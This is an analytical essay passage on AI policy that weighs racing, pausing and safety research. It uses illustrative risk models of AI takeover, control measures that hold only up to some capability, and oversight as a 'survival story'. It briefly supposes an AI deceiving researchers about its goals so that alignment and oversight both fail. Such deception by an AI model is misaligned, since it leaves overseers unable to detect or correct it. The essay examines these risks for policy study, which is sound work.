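Some people accept that AI is dangerous and still want the most careful developer to go as fast as it can. They think somebody will build AGI soon, and that whoever controls it first may be able to dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain that supporters also argue that safety research itself depends on powerful AI. They say a careful leader could build it first and then stop to make it safe. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes one plan that assumes the leading company is responsible and willing to slow down for several months to lower the risk of takeover.

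Anthropic's "race to the top" is a different strategy, in which the company tries to show that responsible practices are possible so that pressure from recruits and customers leads competitors to adopt them. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence and encouraging others to do so. He argues that a company can set an example from second place. He also considers Anthropic's own practices far from adequate, so even if competitors copied them, he thinks the benefit would not justify the racing.

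Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply to the case for racing by arguing that faster development leaves less time for safety research. If racing doubles the speed of development, each generation of AI is in use for half as long before a stronger one replaces it. Researchers have half as much time to learn from each generation, so they know less about safety when AI reaches any given level of capability. Competition also draws people and AI labour away from safety. Nobody knows how much labour the main technical problems require, so a developer that races is betting that they are fairly easy.

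They also argue that racing makes much safety research less useful. Tests for dangerous capabilities or hidden aims protect people only if the developer will hold back an AI that fails them. Methods for controlling an untrustworthy AI work only up to some level of capability, so a developer has to be able to stop before the AI passes that level. They make this point using Carlsmith's frontier-and-range model, in which restraint plays this role.

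Neither argument rules out racing first and stopping later. In an invented example, a developer could reach a certain capability in six months by racing, or in twelve at half the pace, and its rival will reach it in twelve. If computing power is constant and Gan's other equations hold, going at half the pace takes only a quarter as much computing power for capability research, so the developer can raise its safety share from 5 to 42.5 percent.

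| Strategy | Fraction of later hazard that remains |
|---|---|
| Race for six months and carry on at once | 60% |
| Race for six months, then pause for six with research computing power moved to safety | 20% |
| Go at half the pace for twelve months | 13% |

The slower developer learns more because safety research has diminishing returns to computing power, so twelve months of fairly heavy investment produce more knowledge than six months of light investment followed by six of very heavy investment. But the racing developer learns more if research on the stronger AI is over 35 percent more productive than research before it exists. Bostrom's case for a pause just before launch assumes a much larger gain, with research becoming several times more productive once AGI exists. Even then, racing is better only if the stronger AI does little harm during the six extra months the racing developer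 has it. The table leaves out this harm.

The plan fails if the lead disappears, as the 60 percent in the first row shows. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to expect the lead to disappear. On a five-level scale of cybersecurity, experts generally place AI companies at level 2 or 3, while protection against determined theft by a powerful state requires level 5. A rival could also train its own AI on the leader's answers, or sabotage the leader's data centres. Racing also makes the rival more likely to race.

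Armstrong and colleagues' model gives the argument some support. When two teams know each other's skill and each considers losing as bad as a takeover, doubling the leader's advantage from 0.4 to 0.8 lowers the risk from 60 to 20 percent. But this advantage comes from skill the team already has. A team that tries to gain an advantage by cutting precautions raises the risk, so the result supports having a careful leader more than racing to become one.

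All of these calculations also leave out dangers that alignment wouldn't remove. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list four besides misaligned AGI:

- misuse of aligned AGI by whoever controls it,
- a war to stop a rival from getting it,
- a gradual breakdown of social systems,
- a gradual transfer of power to AI that does as individuals ask.

They give particular attention to nuclear war. AI could help a country find its opponent's missiles and submarines, which would make a first strike more tempting. Autonomous weapons could threaten the systems that control a nuclear response, and faster decisions would leave less time to correct a false alarm. Governments reduce such dangers through laws and treaties, which take time to negotiate and require each side to be somewhat open about what it is doing. A developer that used its whole lead for technical safety research would do little to reduce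 these dangers.

### Effort matters most at middling difficulty

If making AI safe is easy, developers will manage it anyway, and if it is extremely hard, nobody will manage it in time. Extra effort would therefore make a difference only if the difficulty lies between these extremes. *Success without dignity* gives some support for the easy end, suggesting that humanity might avoid catastrophe with little additional work. For the hard end, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue in *AI Survival Stories* that overseeing ever more powerful AI would require ever more reliable safety mechanisms, and that there are limits to how reliable people can make them.

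The hazard formula shows when the conclusion follows. The three starting risks in the table are invented. Each halving of the hazard represents the same increase in safety knowledge.

| Difficulty | Takeover probability without extra research | After one halving | After three | After five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5% | 2.5% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Middling | 75% | 50% | 16% | 4% |
| Very hard | 99.9% | 97% | 58% | 19% |

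A modest effort, enough to halve the hazard once, lowers the risk by 25 percentage points in the middling case and by about 3 in each of the other two. Someone who considered the three cases equally likely would expect a reduction of about 10 points, and more than four fifths of it would come from the middling case. That person should choose projects as if the problem were of middling difficulty, despite giving that case only a one-in-three chance.

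Halving the hazard once reduces the risk of takeover most when that risk starts at exactly 75 percent. Below that, there is less risk to remove, and above it, so much hazard remains after the halving that takeover is still likely. Gan's main scenario happens to start at 75 percent, where a small amount of safety knowledge looks most valuable, so its headline reductions are larger than they would be at most other starting points.

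Large efforts, by contrast, lower the risk more in the very hard case than in the middling one. Five halvings lower it by 81 points in the very hard case, with little of that coming from the first halving and 24 points from the third. A government that could afford only a small programme would therefore reduce the risk most if the problem were middling, but one considering a programme lasting many years shouldn't rule it out because the problem might be very hard. If "very hard" means that research cannot reduce the hazard at all, the original argument holds.

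Cappelen and colleagues add that humanity can survive in ways that don't depend on solving the problem. They describe four "survival stories":

- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable AI that has destructive goals.

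Humanity survives if any of these protections works. Destruction here includes extinction, near-extinction and the loss of meaningful choice over thousands of years. It doesn't include a future in which AI holds political control but people keep much of their personal freedom, which would count as a takeover in the other models.

In an invented example, each plateau has a 20 percent chance of happening, alignment would work 40 percent of the time if neither did, and oversight would work 30 percent of the time if alignment failed. The probability of destruction is

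0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.27.

Research that halves the chance of alignment failing lowers this risk to 13 percent. If a technical plateau were 80 percent likely, the same research would lower the risk only from 6.7 to 3.4 percent. The value of safety research therefore depends on whether other protections would have worked without it, as well as on how hard alignment is. As in Carlsmith's chain, each probability must be conditional on the earlier steps. For example, an AI that deceives researchers about its goals might cause both alignment and oversight to fail.

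The stories also call for different kinds of effort. A technical plateau requires very little. People would have to use AI accidents to win support for a ban, since no country can stop a race alone. Cappelen and colleagues recommend pursuing alignment by cooperating with AI so that it is content to live alongside humans. Oversight calls for preventing accidents and closely monitoring AI that may be misaligned.

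Some of this work could conflict. Better monitoring might prevent the small accidents that would have persuaded governments to ban more powerful AI. If alignment turned out to be extremely hard, that ban might have been humanity's best chance. But research that showed how hard alignment was could make a ban more likely, so it would be useful even if it never produced a safe AI. The equations in the other models include neither effect.

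### Invented numbers add false precision

Many people distrust this whole way of reasoning. *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (Breakthrough Journal, November 2026) is by two writers who have spent much of their careers criticising predictions of environmental catastrophe. They say they have no special knowledge of AI, but that experience has taught them to examine the assumptions and mathematics behind "seemingly precise and empirical claims about catastrophic risk", and the path by which the catastrophe would supposedly happen. They add that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and that the useful responses are less sweeping than either side expects.

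Defenders of models reply that people who avoid numbers still make assumptions, but don't state them. Cappelen and colleagues make a similar point about optimists, who can call a story of destruction speculative without explaining how humanity will survive. Asking optimists which survival story they believe, and how likely they think it is, reveals their own speculation.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the case against racing with invented payoffs, which makes it a good test of both claims. In the view of racing's supporters, a country gets 4 if it alone races, 3 if neither country does, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival does. Racing is then better whatever the rival does, although both countries do better if neither races than if both do. To represent the risks of a race, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff from mutual racing from 2 to 1.

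Even with this change, racing is still the better choice. A country gets 4 instead of 3 by racing against a rival that holds back, and 1 instead of 0 by racing against one that doesn't. The result would change only if racing alone became worth less than 3 or a mutual race worth less than 0. The conclusion that racing is in nobody's interest therefore depends on other parts of their case, such as the claims that winning may not bring domination and that a country can influence whether its rival races. They are unsure whether a country should race if its rival certainly will, and they note that extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory, which could justify a payoff below 0.

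The numbers reveal this hidden premise, which a reader of the prose alone could easily miss. Their precision is also not misleading, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum tell readers to pay attention only to the order of the payoffs, and replacing the 1 with 0.2 or 1.9 makes no difference.

The critics have a better case where the size of a number matters. The same one-year pause left a risk of 40 or 72 percent, depending on the assumptions about productivity. A politician who quoted the 40 percent as a finding would mislead people, even though the arithmetic is correct. Reporting both results together prevents this mistake and shows that the disagreement is about productivity.

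A single probability can also make a disputed premise easy to miss. Gan's 75 percent depends on the assumption that AI might pursue goals of its own, which the Breakthrough writers do not believe. Someone who thought there was a one in ten chance that the danger was real would start from 7.5 percent, and a pause that lowers 75 percent to 40 percent would lower that person's estimate to 4 percent. The proportional benefit would be the same, but the case for an expensive pause would be much weaker. The equations also don't describe how a takeover would happen, so they can't meet the demand to examine its path.

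Informal judgments have the opposite problem, as Paul Christiano's shows. Christiano helped invent a standard method for training AI on human feedback and is a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of takeover at about even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He hopes they will do better, but expects the risk to remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies.

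A 50 percent risk corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.69, half of Gan's full-speed figure. If all of Gan's hazards were halved and the fitted productivity stayed the same, a year's pause would lower the risk from 50 to 23 percent. Christiano might consider 23 percent exceptionally high, in which case he and Gan could agree about how much a pause achieves. Or he might expect realistic policies to leave the risk at 40 percent, because research is less productive or governments won't allow a year's delay. "Exceptionally high" could describe either figure, but the two have very different implications for how much governments should give up for a pause. Christiano does base his judgment on detailed evidence about how AI behaves, including the Hugging Face attack, that Gan's equations leave out.

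The table sets a result in favour of each argument beside one against it.

| Argument | Assumption it needs | Supporting result | Opposing result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research is neglected, so more effort greatly lowers risk | Research is productive and developers don't speed up much in response | A 25 percent safety share lowers the risk from 75 to 46 percent | Extra research lowers the risk by only 7 points at a quarter of the fitted productivity |
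| A year or two lets safety catch up | The delay comes early and developers use it well | A two-year pause lowers the risk to 18 percent | It lowers the risk only to 69 percent if a year of research removes a tenth of later hazard |
| The careful developer should race and spend its lead on safety | Stronger AI makes research more productive, and the lead lasts | Armstrong and colleagues' leader takes more precautions when its advantage is larger | Half the pace leaves 13 percent of later hazard, compared with 20 percent for racing and pausing |
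| Effort matters most at middling difficulty | The extra effort is small | Halving the hazard removes 25 points of risk at 75 percent, but about 3 at 5 or 99.9 percent | Five halvings remove the most risk in the very hard case |
| Invented numbers add false precision | Readers treat the results as measurements | A one-year pause leaves a risk of 40 or 72 percent, depending on an unmeasured input | Payoffs for a race reveal that its added risks alone don't make holding back the better choice |
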